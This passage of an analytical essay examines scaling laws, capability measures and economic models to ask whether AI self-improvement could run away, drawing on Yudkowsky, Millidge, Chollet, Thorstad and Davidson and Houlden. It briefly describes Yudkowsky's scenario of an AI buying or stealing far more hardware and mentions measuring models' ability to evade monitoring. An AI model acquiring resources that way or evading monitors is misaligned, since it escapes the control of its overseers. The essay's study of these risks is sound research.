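$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha(C-D)}}$$

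where $C$ is the model's ability, $D$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha$ how sharply scores rise with ability. (In this section $C$ means ability and no longer compute.) A model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. With $\alpha = 1$, a model one unit better scores 73 percent, two units better 88 percent, and three units better 95 percent.

Nobody observes ability or difficulty directly, so a computer adjusts all the values of $C$, $D$ and $\alpha$ together until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. The 2025 fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared if other models' scores link their tests.

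Many scales fit the data equally well. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every $\alpha$ gives the same predicted scores, and so does adding a constant to every ability and difficulty. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and an $\alpha$ of 1. On that scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.81 and GPT-5 2.65. The public index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026). One unit on the original scale therefore equals about 24 ECI points.

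A single number also hides differences in what models are good at. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that involved images. The available benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and are often less messy than real work.

To isolate the effect of compute, Ho and colleagues looked at three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, each with four sizes trained by the same method. Within a generation, ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

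$$C = k \ln F + b$$

Here $F$ is training compute, and $b$ is higher for better methods. The average $k$ was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units, or 9 ECI points. For the three generations, $k$ was 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12. The estimate of $k$ is uncertain because it is based on only twelve models.

### The choice of unit

A straight line against the logarithm of compute looks like a very poor return, since every further 9 points cost ten times as much as the last. But the index is itself a kind of logarithm. Rearranging the formula for the score gives

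$$\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = e^{\alpha(C-D)}$$

The left side is the odds of a correct answer, if the score is the share of questions answered correctly. Adding a fixed amount to ability multiplies these odds by a fixed factor. On a benchmark with $\alpha = 1$, the odds therefore grow as $F^{0.168}$, which is a power law in compute.

Time horizon gives a steeper power law. Comparing the ability scores with METR's measurements, Ho and colleagues found that

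$$\text{time horizon} = e^{3.69\,C - 4.58}$$

fits fairly well, explaining about 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. Substituting the line for compute gives a time horizon that grows as $F^{3.69 \times 0.168}$, or $F^{0.62}$.

| Measure of progress | Effect of ten times the compute |
|---|---|
| Total loss, 2020 law | falls 11% |
| Reducible loss, 2022 law | falls 30% |
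| Epoch Capabilities Index | gains about 9 points |
| Odds of a correct answer ($\alpha = 1$) | rise 47% |
| Time horizon | becomes about 4.2 times as long |

The last three rows describe the same models. One could also define ability as $e^{12C}$, which grows roughly as the square of compute and so gives increasing returns. This definition ranks every model in the same order and fits the benchmark scores just as well. Whether ability grows more slowly than compute therefore depends on the unit chosen for ability.

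Claims about acceleration have the same problem. Before looking for changes in the trend, Epoch AI takes the logarithm of the time horizon to put it on a roughly linear scale. A time horizon that doubles every seven months is a straight line on that scale but a steepening curve on a graph in hours.

The unit for ability cancels out if the chain ends in something with its own unit, such as dollars. Measuring ability in hours instead of ECI points makes the link from compute to ability look steeper, but it makes the link from ability to dollars shallower by the same factor. The relevant quantity for investment is how many more dollars ten times the compute brings in, and for self-improvement it is how much faster further research goes.

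The exponent of 0.62 is a rough estimate. The link from compute to ability comes from LLaMA models without reasoning training, while the link from ability to time horizon comes from models built by different methods, some trained to reason. Using the lowest and highest slopes for LLaMA gives exponents of 0.44 and 0.74.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Late in 2026, two AI companies disagreed in public about how well loss tracks ability. Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for safety standards. In Kaplan's summary of the plan, companies would set common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross one until they got better at understanding and monitoring AI behavior.

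OpenAI's record suggests that small reductions in loss can bring large gains in ability. overfeed.news reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76, only 16 percent below GPT-4's, began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70. But Yudkowsky remarks, in a comment that appears in Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

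Kaplan agreed that loss helps forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training, but objected that it doesn't reflect what happens afterwards. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces the figures behind this objection.

| Model | Loss after the first stage | Anthropic's ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |

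GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four but only the third-highest ability. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's internal version of the ECI, which relies mostly on its private benchmarks. The reference page *Epoch AI* says these scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

Comparing GPT-4o with GPT-4.5 avoids much of the problem, because neither is a reasoning model. GPT-4.5's loss was 3 percent lower. Its ability was 0.32 units higher on the original scale of Ho and colleagues, which corresponds under their formula to a time horizon about three times as long. That implies an elasticity of time horizon with respect to loss of about −37. At Chinchilla's budget, one percent more compute lowers the total loss by about 0.02 percent, so the elasticity of time horizon with respect to compute would be about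 0.02 × 37, or 0.7, close to the 0.62 from the LLaMA models. The agreement may be luck, because the estimate uses only one pair of models and combines losses on code with a scaling law for general text. It still illustrates how the exponent on compute can be tiny for loss but much larger for task length.

Reinforcement learning adds a second path from compute to ability. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities along each path, then add the products. A return calculated from loss alone leaves out the second path. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's graph as evidence that almost all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from later stages of training.

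Kaplan also objects to using loss as a limit. A company can shift its score by changing how it trains the model or formats the test. If a limit covered only the first stage of training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes can be compared. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) adds that OpenAI's essays don't mention outside checks, whereas Kaplan's post discusses evaluators who work inside the companies. Kaplan would combine several measures, including general ability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

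Loss and ability have also diverged over time. Cotra and Denain, with Cunningham, found a sevenfold acceleration in OpenAI's loss, but the ECI shows no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's hypothesis that the gap arises because models differ in how well they use several output tokens. A model that gains a lot from writing out its reasoning could keep up on benchmarks despite a higher loss. Ord suspects instead that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts that, but notes that OpenAI itself says the sample of test code was small.

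### Revenue and training cost

*The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how demand for a model depends on its ability, comparing 93 model versions available between 2024 and 2026. A model one standard deviation more capable has about eight times the demand when ability is measured with the ECI, and about six times when it is measured with the study's own index.

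The best ECI score in the study's data rose by 1.16 standard deviations a year. If that corresponds to the 14 points a year that the best models have gained since reasoning models appeared, one standard deviation is about 12 points. Ten times the compute adds about 9 points, which would multiply demand by nearly five, an elasticity of demand with respect to compute of about 0.68.

An elasticity below one means diminishing returns, but the investment can still pay. Suppose that revenue follows demand and a company earns $5 billion from a model that cost $1 billion to train. At an elasticity of 0.68, a $10 billion model would earn about $24 billion, which is $19 billion more revenue for an extra $9 billion in training costs. A $100 billion model would earn about $115 billion, but the $91 billion increase over the $10 billion model would barely cover the extra $90 billion in training costs.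 The company should stop around there, although revenue would still be rising.

The estimate of 0.68 has a serious weakness as a measure of return. It compares models that were competing in the same weeks, so much of a better model's extra demand may come from rivals' customers. If every company trains a better model at once, those gains largely cancel out. A model that isn't improved loses demand as its rivals get better. The study estimates this loss, which it calls the Red Queen rate, at about 90 percent a year. A company may therefore spend heavily on training just to keep its customers.

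Comparing total revenue with total training cost avoids this problem but creates others. Both have grown quickly, and any two quantities that grow exponentially look like a power law when plotted against each other. Ord cites an estimate that training compute grew fourfold each year. If revenue tripled each year because more businesses had heard of chatbots, the graph would show an exponent of $\ln 3/\ln 4$, or 0.79, even if the extra compute had contributed nothing. Better methods were also raising ability over the same years, and on the graph those gains would look like returns on compute too.

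Company accounts can also understate the return on training a model. Suppose each model earns twice its training cost in the year after training, and each new model costs five times as much as the last. A $1 billion model earns $2 billion while the company is spending $5 billion on its successor. The accounts then show a loss of $3 billion and, a year later, a loss of $15 billion, although each model earned twice what it cost to train. AI companies seldom publish what an individual model cost to train or how much it earned, so outsiders can't easily tell a sound investment of this kind from a poor one. The cost of the final training run also leaves out failed runs, experiments, salaries and the computing power needed to serve customers.

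Even a reliable figure would measure the wrong link for self-improvement, because a company earns no revenue directly from models it uses for its own research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimizing training code, from broad ones that matter to the wider economy. A model could improve rapidly at optimizing training code and sell no better than its predecessor. It could also become much more useful to customers, for example by learning to handle their paperwork, without helping anyone find a better training method.

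## Does sublinear scaling rule out runaway self-improvement?

Self-improvement depends on how much an AI system's ability contributes to its own further improvement. In 2013, Yudkowsky proposed expressing this return as a single number. In *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* (2022), the AI researcher Beren Millidge used scaling laws to estimate this number and concluded that scaling alone is unlikely to cause a rapid takeoff, meaning a quick rise from roughly human ability to far beyond it.

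### The reproduction factor

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms. Physicists write $k$ for the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. Yudkowsky asks for the equivalent number in AI. If a system becomes one unit better and uses the extra ability to improve itself, how many further units does it gain?

If $k$ stays the same from round to round, a first improvement of one unit leads to a total gain of

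$$1 + k + k^2 + k^3 + \dots$$

When $k$ is below one, the gains form a geometric series with a finite total of $1/(1-k)$, which is 2 units if $k$ is 0.5 and 10 units if $k$ is 0.9. When $k$ is exactly one, every round adds one more unit, so ability grows steadily without limit. When $k$ is above one, each round adds more than the last. If $k$ is 1.1, the fiftieth round after the first improvement adds about 117 units.

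Yudkowsky calls the outcome of a low $k$ an "intelligence fizzle". For example, suppose a system's return is only the base-ten logarithm of the work invested. Then 1,000 units of work return 3. Reinvesting those 3 units raises the return to 3.0013, and reinvesting again adds almost nothing. A $k$ slightly above one would produce an "intelligence combustion", similar to the compound growth of the world economy, and a $k$ far above one would produce an intelligence explosion.

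Even a fizzle could speed up progress a lot. Enrico Fermi's team started the first nuclear reactor in Chicago in December 1942 by pulling out a control rod in stages. While $k$ was below one, the neutron level rose after each stage and then steadied. Similarly, if human researchers supply one unit of improvement a month and $k$ is 0.9, progress settles at ten units a month, ten times faster than before. It would die away if the researchers stopped working.

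The speed of self-improvement also depends on how long each round takes. When Fermi's reactor reached a $k$ of 1.0006, its neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerged after a delay, and without them $k$ would have been below one. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a $k$ of 1.0006, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. For the same reason, Yudkowsky expects a self-improving AI to prefer gains it can reinvest quickly. A gain of 0.1 percent an hour would grow to more than 6,000-fold in a year if it kept compounding, so rewriting code could be worth more than waiting a year for chips that bring a hundredfold gain.

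### Evidence from fossils and chess

Nobody could measure $k$ for AI in 2013, so Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the history of other kinds of intelligence. *Australopithecus* took about 3.2 million years to evolve into *Homo erectus*, which took about 1.8 million years to evolve into modern humans. If each gain in intelligence had required exponentially more natural selection, the second step should have taken much longer than the first.

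Brain size provides a second clue. The human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy, yet it grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Yudkowsky infers that improvements in how the brain worked made a larger brain more worthwhile. If extra thinking had been of little use, then after a mutation let the brain do the same thinking with less energy, natural selection would have favored a smaller brain and left more energy for the rest of the body.

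Natural selection improved brains from outside, at a roughly steady rate, and the improved brains didn't redesign themselves. If steady outside pressure produced steady gains, the argument goes, then an AI that redesigns itself should improve faster and faster as it becomes more able. Yudkowsky describes this as folding the curve in on itself.

This evidence is weak partly because we have no scale for checking whether the step to *Homo erectus* and the step to modern humans were equal gains. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger as competition between early humans came to depend more on their brains, in which case the second step took less time but not necessarily less selection.

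Yudkowsky replies that the mathematics of evolution limits how far returns could have fallen. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction $s$ has about a $2s$ chance of spreading through the whole population, and this takes about $2\ln(N)/s$ generations in a population of $N$. With a 3 percent advantage and a population of 100,000, the chance is 6 percent and the spread takes 768 generations. If new mutations affecting intelligence had brought much smaller advantages, few would have spread.

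But this limit applies to fitness, which can differ from intelligence. Yudkowsky concedes that if people chose mates who seemed even slightly cleverer, a small gain in ability could bring a large gain in fitness. Neanderthals may have had larger brains than modern humans, which suggests the returns on brain size had levelled off by then.

Engineers might also face a different pattern of difficulty than evolution did. Yudkowsky argues that anything blind evolution can improve should be easier for engineers to improve, because they can plan ahead. But if the early steps were much easier for engineers and the later ones only slightly easier, their progress would slow where evolution's did not. Yudkowsky thinks that is improbable but doesn't rule it out.

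Chess programs allow a cleaner comparison between resources and methods. Giving a fixed program exponentially more computing power raises its Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength, only linearly. Improving the program has raised ratings far more. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that defeated the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, performed 11.8 billion operations a second and was rated around 2,700. A later program, Deep Rybka 3, was rated 3,202 with about a fifth of the computing power, 2.4 billion operations a second. A player with a 500-point advantage should take about 95 percent of the points in a match.

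The return on better methods can therefore be large even when the return on hardware is poor, as in chess. The chess example is not evidence about self-improvement, however, because people wrote the better programs. A program that wins more games is no better at writing chess programs, so its $k$ is zero.

Yudkowsky also lists cases that point the other way, such as the exponential growth in scientific papers without a matching acceleration in technological change. No single law covers all of these cases. The fossil and chess evidence counts against the claim that greater intelligence always requires exponentially more resources, but it doesn't establish Yudkowsky's belief that $k$ is far above one for AI.

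### Millidge's argument from scaling laws

By 2022 there was much more evidence from AI itself. Millidge noted that Yudkowsky's paper predated most of modern machine learning and proposed updating it with scaling laws. The argument has four steps:

1. Performance improves with compute and data as a strongly sublinear power law, so equal gains require ever more resources.
2. Self-improvement runs away only if $k$ is above one.
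3. Sublinear scaling implies that $k$ is below one.
4. Scaling up existing models is therefore unlikely, on its own, to cause a rapid takeoff.

Millidge presented this as the start of a joint investigation and was most uncertain about how far a lower loss would help a system obtain more compute. Millidge also thought scaling might take a model past a threshold of ability that allowed stronger forms of self-improvement. Another reservation was that the returns on AI improving its own algorithms were largely unknown, because no automatically designed machine-learning method was widely used at the time. Millidge wanted researchers to measure those returns as soon as possible.

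The first step is true of loss, but the exponent depends on how ability is measured, and it is about 0.62 for time horizon. So an exponent of 0.05 or 0.15 can't be the return on intelligence in general.

The second step holds if $k$ is constant and the system gets no outside help. With outside help, a $k$ just below one can still make progress many times faster.

The third step is the weakest. A scaling exponent measures the return on added resources while the method stays fixed, whereas $k$ measures how much ability contributes to further gains in ability. Two companies could have models that follow the same scaling law but differ in $k$. If one company's model only writes poetry, its $k$ is zero. The other company's model might do research and double algorithmic efficiency every month. Each doubling would help as much as doubling the compute, without the company buying anything. If better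 models also find the next doubling sooner, progress can accelerate while the scaling exponent stays the same.

Deriving $k$ from the exponent requires knowing how a more able system uses its ability. It could earn money to buy more compute, or it could find better methods. Millidge's fourth step covers only the first use, and the argument is strong for that case.

### Using ability to obtain compute

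Suppose that ability $P$ grows with compute $C$ as $P = C^a$, and that a system with ability $P$ acquires new compute at the rate $P^b$. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

$$\frac{dC}{dt} = C^{ab}$$

Dividing by $C$ gives the proportional growth rate, $C^{ab-1}$. As compute accumulates, this rate rises if $ab$ is above one and falls if $ab$ is below one. Ability is a power of compute, so its growth rate rises or falls with that of compute. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) sets out the general rule for equations of this kind.

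With $a = 0.15$, growth accelerates only if $b$ is above $1/0.15$, or about 6.7, which means that a system twice as able would have to acquire compute more than 100 times as fast.

| $b$ | $ab$ | First doubling of ability | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 35 years | 885 years | about 22,500 years |
| 6.67 | 1 | 4.6 years | 4.6 years | 4.6 years |
| 8 | 1.2 | 3.0 years | 1.2 years | 0.5 years |

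Even when doubling ability quadruples the rate of acquiring compute, as in the first row, progress almost stops. A shallow scaling law is therefore a serious obstacle to a system that improves only by getting bigger.

Whether growth speeds up or slows depends on the product $ab$, in which the unit of ability cancels out. By the earlier estimate, demand for a model rises by 0.68 percent when its training compute rises by one percent. If revenue follows demand and a company spends a fixed share of its revenue on compute, $ab$ is roughly 0.68, so growth slows. The figure is probably lower for the industry as a whole, because some of a better model's customers come from its rivals.

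A system might also obtain a lot of compute at once, as in Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI buying or stealing access to many times its original hardware. Under the 2022 scaling law, a thousandfold increase in compute would cut the reducible loss by about two-thirds. That might be enough to reach an important threshold, but it would be a one-off gain unless the improved system could keep increasing its compute a thousandfold.

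### A return that changes along the way

The simple model assumes that $k$ is constant, but Millidge acknowledges that it probably depends on the system's current intelligence, goals and surroundings. In noughts and crosses, for example, more intelligence doesn't help a player who already never loses. Even in a complex world, returns presumably fall below one at some very high level of intelligence, but the return near human ability matters most for the next few decades.

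The return on self-improvement may also differ between kinds of work. A system could be good at speeding up code, where a test quickly shows whether a change worked, but poor at choosing research questions, where it may take months to find out whether a choice was good. The overall return would then depend on how much each kind of work limits progress on the rest.

Even a brief period with $k$ above one can have a large effect. In an invented example, $k$ starts at 1.3 and falls by 0.1 each round. The gains are 1, 1.3, 1.56 and 1.72 units before levelling off and shrinking, and their total is about 12 units. Someone who saw only the first few rounds might expect progress to accelerate forever. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a survey, argues that gains over a few generations of AI systems don't establish sustained acceleration. A large gain in one generation doesn't necessarily shorten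 the time to the next, and checking improvements may require more resources.

$k$ could also rise as AI becomes more capable. It might be low while people still have to do part of the research, then exceed one when AI can do all of it. Millidge thinks a sudden rise near the human level is unlikely, because scaling exponents have stayed almost constant over many orders of magnitude. But $k$ can change even if the exponent doesn't. Millidge suggests a better test: measure more direct forms of self-improvement in small, safe models and see whether the return stays constant as the models grow.

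Yudkowsky expected self-improving systems without outside help to either get stuck early or improve rapidly, with few making slow, steady progress. Current AI systems don't test this prediction because people still do part of the work of improving them.

### Chollet's case against an explosion

François Chollet, who created the neural network software library Keras, argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Yudkowsky answered it passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published both this reply and Yudkowsky's 2013 paper.

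Chollet first argues that general intelligence doesn't exist. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no problem-solving method beats random guessing across all possible problems, and concludes that every form of intelligence must be specialised. MIRI replies that most of those possible problems have no pattern to learn, unlike problems in the real world. For example, one rule estimates how often a coin lands heads from its past tosses. After 150 heads and 75 tails, it gives about a two-thirds chance of another head. The same rule works for coins with any other bias and loses little accuracy if the coin is fair. Some methods are therefore more general than others in a world with patterns, and the theorem sets no useful limit on AI.

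Chollet also argues that people with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things because their surroundings hold them back, and that an AI with a superhuman brain would face the same limits. MIRI replies that human brains are too similar to settle the matter, since nobody has a brain 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than average, and that the variation among chimpanzees would not have revealed what humans could do. MIRI also cites AlphaGo Zero, a Google DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed centuries of human knowledge of the game in three days.

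AlphaGo Zero shows that the best human performance need not be a limit, but it is weaker evidence about the speed of self-improvement. Go has exact rules, and playing and scoring a game takes little compute, whereas an AI researcher may have to train a large model to find out whether an idea works.

Chollet's strongest argument is that science already improves itself, yet its progress has been roughly linear. Scientists use their discoveries to make better tools, which help them discover more. But whenever one part of science speeds up, another becomes a bottleneck, and as knowledge grows, it takes longer to learn and is harder to coordinate. Chollet argues that civilisation as a whole improves its problem-solving in the same way, and that AI would simply join that process.

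MIRI points out in its reply that the world economy has grown exponentially, even though it also feeds its output back into growth and runs into bottlenecks. This refutes Chollet's general claim that such systems can't grow exponentially in practice. But it doesn't show that AI could keep accelerating with constant outside inputs, because the world's population and stock of machines were growing too.

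In his reply, Yudkowsky largely accepts Chollet's description of recent science but blames human institutions and the need to teach every new person from scratch. He then imagines AI researchers thinking 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but no new physical experiments. He guesses that progress might be only 50 times faster, because experiments would still take time, but even that would be a large increase.

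The figure of 50 is a guess, but the example shows a case missing from the history of science, in which research also improves the researchers. Scientists have improved their tools and knowledge while their brains stayed much the same, so their record provides little evidence about that case. It does give good reason to expect bottlenecks, which a self-improving AI would also have to overcome.

### Thorstad's growth objections

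In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects specifically to the strong claim that self-improving AI will keep accelerating until it is orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs strong evidence and that its defenders haven't provided it.

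This is a reasonable demand, but how strong the evidence must be depends on the claim. A period in which AI makes its own development several times faster would be far less extraordinary than growth towards infinity. Thorstad separates the hypothesis from weaker economic claims, which "merit serious consideration".

**Ideas get harder to find.** Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The easy fish go first, so later catches take longer. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. AI researchers might work faster than people, but ideas would get harder to find for them too. Even a slow decline in research productivity would become large over many rounds of self-improvement.

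The best reply to the argument from diminishing returns is that each round of improvement can also increase the amount of research AI can do. Suppose each round doubles that amount but makes the next improvement 1.5 times as hard to find. The next round then takes three-quarters as long, despite the diminishing returns. If the next improvement is instead 2.5 times as hard to find, the round takes 1.25 times as long and progress slows. Whether progress speeds up depends on whether the amount of research grows faster than the difficulty of finding improvements.

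*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes that comparison using data on recent AI progress. Its model assumes that ideas get harder to find and holds the number of human researchers and the amount of computing hardware constant. Progress can then accelerate only if AI's share of research tasks and its work per unit of compute both grow quickly enough. Acceleration was self-sustaining in 49 percent of simulations that varied the uncertain inputs.

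That result shows that diminishing returns alone don't rule out an explosion, though it doesn't make one likely. The model leaves out shortages of compute for training and for experiments, either of which might lower the figure.

One slow part can limit how much a whole process speeds up. If the steps that take nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become instantaneous and the rest don't speed up, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Thorstad expects some part of AI development, such as building chip factories or supplying electricity, to be a bottleneck of this kind.

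The limit is less strict if researchers can rearrange their work. In Tadepalli's model, people concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, and extra work on one task can partly make up for less work on another. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of research tasks and has unlimited compute. If tasks can't replace one another at all, research output rises tenfold, as in Thorstad's example. With the degree of substitution Tadepalli assumes, it could rise about 370-fold.

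Compute is limited, however. If the available compute supplies only ten times as much labour as the human researchers, total output rises to about eleven times its original level, even with this substitution. AI that can do more kinds of research therefore doesn't remove the need for AI that does research with less compute.

Transistors are now so small that it is hard to shrink them further or supply them with more power without overheating them. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet similar obstacles eventually. The usual reply is that a limit matters only once growth gets close to it. Yudkowsky notes that nerve signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light and argues that thinking a million times faster than a human is physically possible. That leaves a lot of room for faster hardware, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone could build it or how much better AI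 software can become.

**Intelligence grows more slowly than computing power.** The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Thorstad points out that if intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times more intelligent. Exponential increases in computing power have produced only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, weather forecasting and protein folding. Thorstad also cites scaling laws as evidence, and challenges defenders of the singularity hypothesis to find plausible measures of intelligence that grow exponentially.

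Time horizon now provides a non-logarithmic measure of AI capability. For leading AI systems, it has doubled every four to seven months, according to the METR figures that Tadepalli uses. Elo ratings and the Epoch Capabilities Index, by contrast, are each a kind of logarithm.

But the growth in time horizon came from rapidly growing compute as well as better methods, and the exponent of 0.62 is below one. Thorstad can therefore accept the new measure and still argue that ability grows more slowly than the resources used to produce it. As with Millidge's argument, this is a serious problem for a system that improves only by buying more compute, but how quickly a system could find better methods remains an open question.

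Thorstad also criticises the opposite inference, that a gain in intelligence brings an equally large gain in the ability to design AI. The philosopher David Chalmers had defended this inference by arguing that a relatively small difference between Alan Turing and an average person decided whether a computer got designed at all. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than him but much worse at designing computers. Turing also worked when the field was new and the easiest discoveries had not yet been made, so the example can't show that returns would stay high over many rounds of improvement.

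## When one improvement speeds up the next

Scaling laws help estimate the gain from a better method, but not the research needed to find one. Most attempts to work out whether AI research could accelerate start from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. It explains how technology can improve at a steady rate while the number of researchers keeps growing.

### The Jones equation

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, apply a version of this model to AI. Leaving out constants, it is

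$$\frac{dA}{dt} = L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency and $L$ is the amount of research labour. ($L$ and $\beta$ had other meanings in the scaling laws.) The left side is how much efficiency the researchers add per unit of time. Dividing by $A$ gives the growth rate:

$$g = L^{\lambda} A^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much faster research progresses when more researchers work at once. If $\lambda$ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. It is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results.

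The exponent $\beta$ describes how fast ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 0.7, then once efficiency has doubled, the same researchers increase it at $2^{-0.7}$, or 62 percent, of its earlier growth rate, so the next doubling takes 1.62 times as long.

With a constant number of researchers, growth therefore slows whenever $\beta$ is above zero. To keep the growth rate constant, $L^{\lambda}$ has to grow as fast as $A^{\beta}$. This means that $\lambda$ times the growth rate of labour equals $\beta$ times the growth rate of efficiency, and the ratio of the two growth rates is

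$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}$$

This ratio is the *return to research*, the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Economists can estimate it from past growth in research effort and efficiency, without measuring $\lambda$ or $\beta$ separately.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can do twice as much research, so $L$ grows in proportion to $A$. Davidson and Houlden make this link exact by measuring AI software in copies. If an improvement makes each AI researcher faster or more capable, they count it as the number of extra copies that would help research by the same amount.

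Putting $A$ in place of $L$ gives

$$g = A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate now rises with efficiency if $\lambda > \beta$, or equivalently $r > 1$. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{\beta-\lambda}$ times as long as the one before.

Take $\lambda = 1$, and suppose that the first doubling takes a year.

| | $\beta$ = 0.7 | $\beta$ = 1 | $\beta$ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to research, $r$ | 1.43 | 1 | 0.71 |
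| Research needed, compared with the last doubling | 1.62 times | 2 times | 2.64 times |
| AI researchers, compared with the last doubling | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| Time taken, compared with the last doubling | 0.81 times | the same | 1.32 times |
| Length of the tenth doubling | 1.8 months | 1 year | 12 years |
| Total for ten doublings | 4.7 years | 10 years | 47 years |

Ideas get harder to find in all three columns. With $\beta$ at 0.7, the tenth doubling requires 79 times as much research as the first, but it takes less than two months because 512 times as many AI researchers are working on it.

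The falling number of new drugs per research dollar, which Thorstad cites, is therefore evidence only that $\beta$ was above zero in drug research. To show that AI progress would slow down, a critic needs evidence that $\beta$ is above $\lambda$ in AI research.

In this model, $r$ is the same as Yudkowsky's $k$. If efficiency rises by one percent, AI does one percent more research, which eventually raises efficiency by a further $r$ percent.

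When $r$ is above one, the doubling times form a geometric series with a finite total. With $\beta$ at 0.7, they add up to a little over five years, at which point the equation gives infinite efficiency. No real system could reach that, so the equation must stop being accurate before then.

### The limits of a larger workforce

Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and Davidson and Houlden hold that computing power constant. In their model, doubling the thinking devoted to research therefore less than doubles the pace of progress, even if no effort is duplicated. They estimate the exponent on thinking at 0.5. For extra copies working in parallel, they multiply this exponent by a $\lambda$ of 0.6, which gives 0.3.

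Suppose a company replaces each human researcher with 30 equally able AI copies that each think 30 times as fast, giving it 900 times as much research labour. The extra copies speed up progress by a factor of $30^{0.3}$, or 2.8. The extra speed multiplies that by $30^{0.5}$, or 5.5, a larger gain because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work. Together they make progress about 15 times faster. After comparing this with surveys and other estimates, Davidson and Houlden settled on a more cautious central figure of 8.

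This is a single jump in speed, and later changes in speed depend on $r$, which now equals 0.3 divided by $\beta$. A lower exponent on labour also makes any acceleration more gradual. With $r$ at 1.43 and an exponent of 0.3, each doubling takes 0.94 times as long as the last, compared with 0.81 in the table.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) objects to treating $\lambda$ as a constant. If doubling the workforce always speeds up progress by the same factor, then a large enough workforce can make progress arbitrarily fast. But no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find possible improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

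AI research has similar sequences, since some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones. A million AI researchers would also need some way to avoid all trying the same thing. Trammell argues that at any moment there is a limit to how many researchers can work usefully at once, and that better tools for dividing and coordinating work raise that limit. A company might raise it a lot by switching from people to AI, because AI copies can share code and experiment records without years of training. Further increases would then depend on new tools.

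The table shows why this could matter even when $r$ is above one. With $\beta$ at 0.7, each doubling of efficiency takes 1.62 times as much research as the last, while the AI workforce doubles.

- If the limit on useful researchers also doubles, nothing changes, and each doubling takes 0.81 times as long as the last.
- If the limit rises 1.8-fold, each doubling takes 0.9 times as long. Progress still accelerates, but more slowly.
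- If the limit rises only 1.62-fold, every doubling takes the same time. Progress may be much faster than it was with human researchers, but it no longer accelerates.

Acceleration in Trammell's model therefore requires an $r$ above one, but that may not be enough. Researchers have barely studied how fast the limit would rise. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same research problem for a fixed time and recording the group size at which extra agents stop helping.

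### The three-factor condition

The assumption that research grows in proportion to efficiency combines two steps, which Cunningham and colleagues treat separately. A better method has to produce a more capable AI system, and that system has to add to research.

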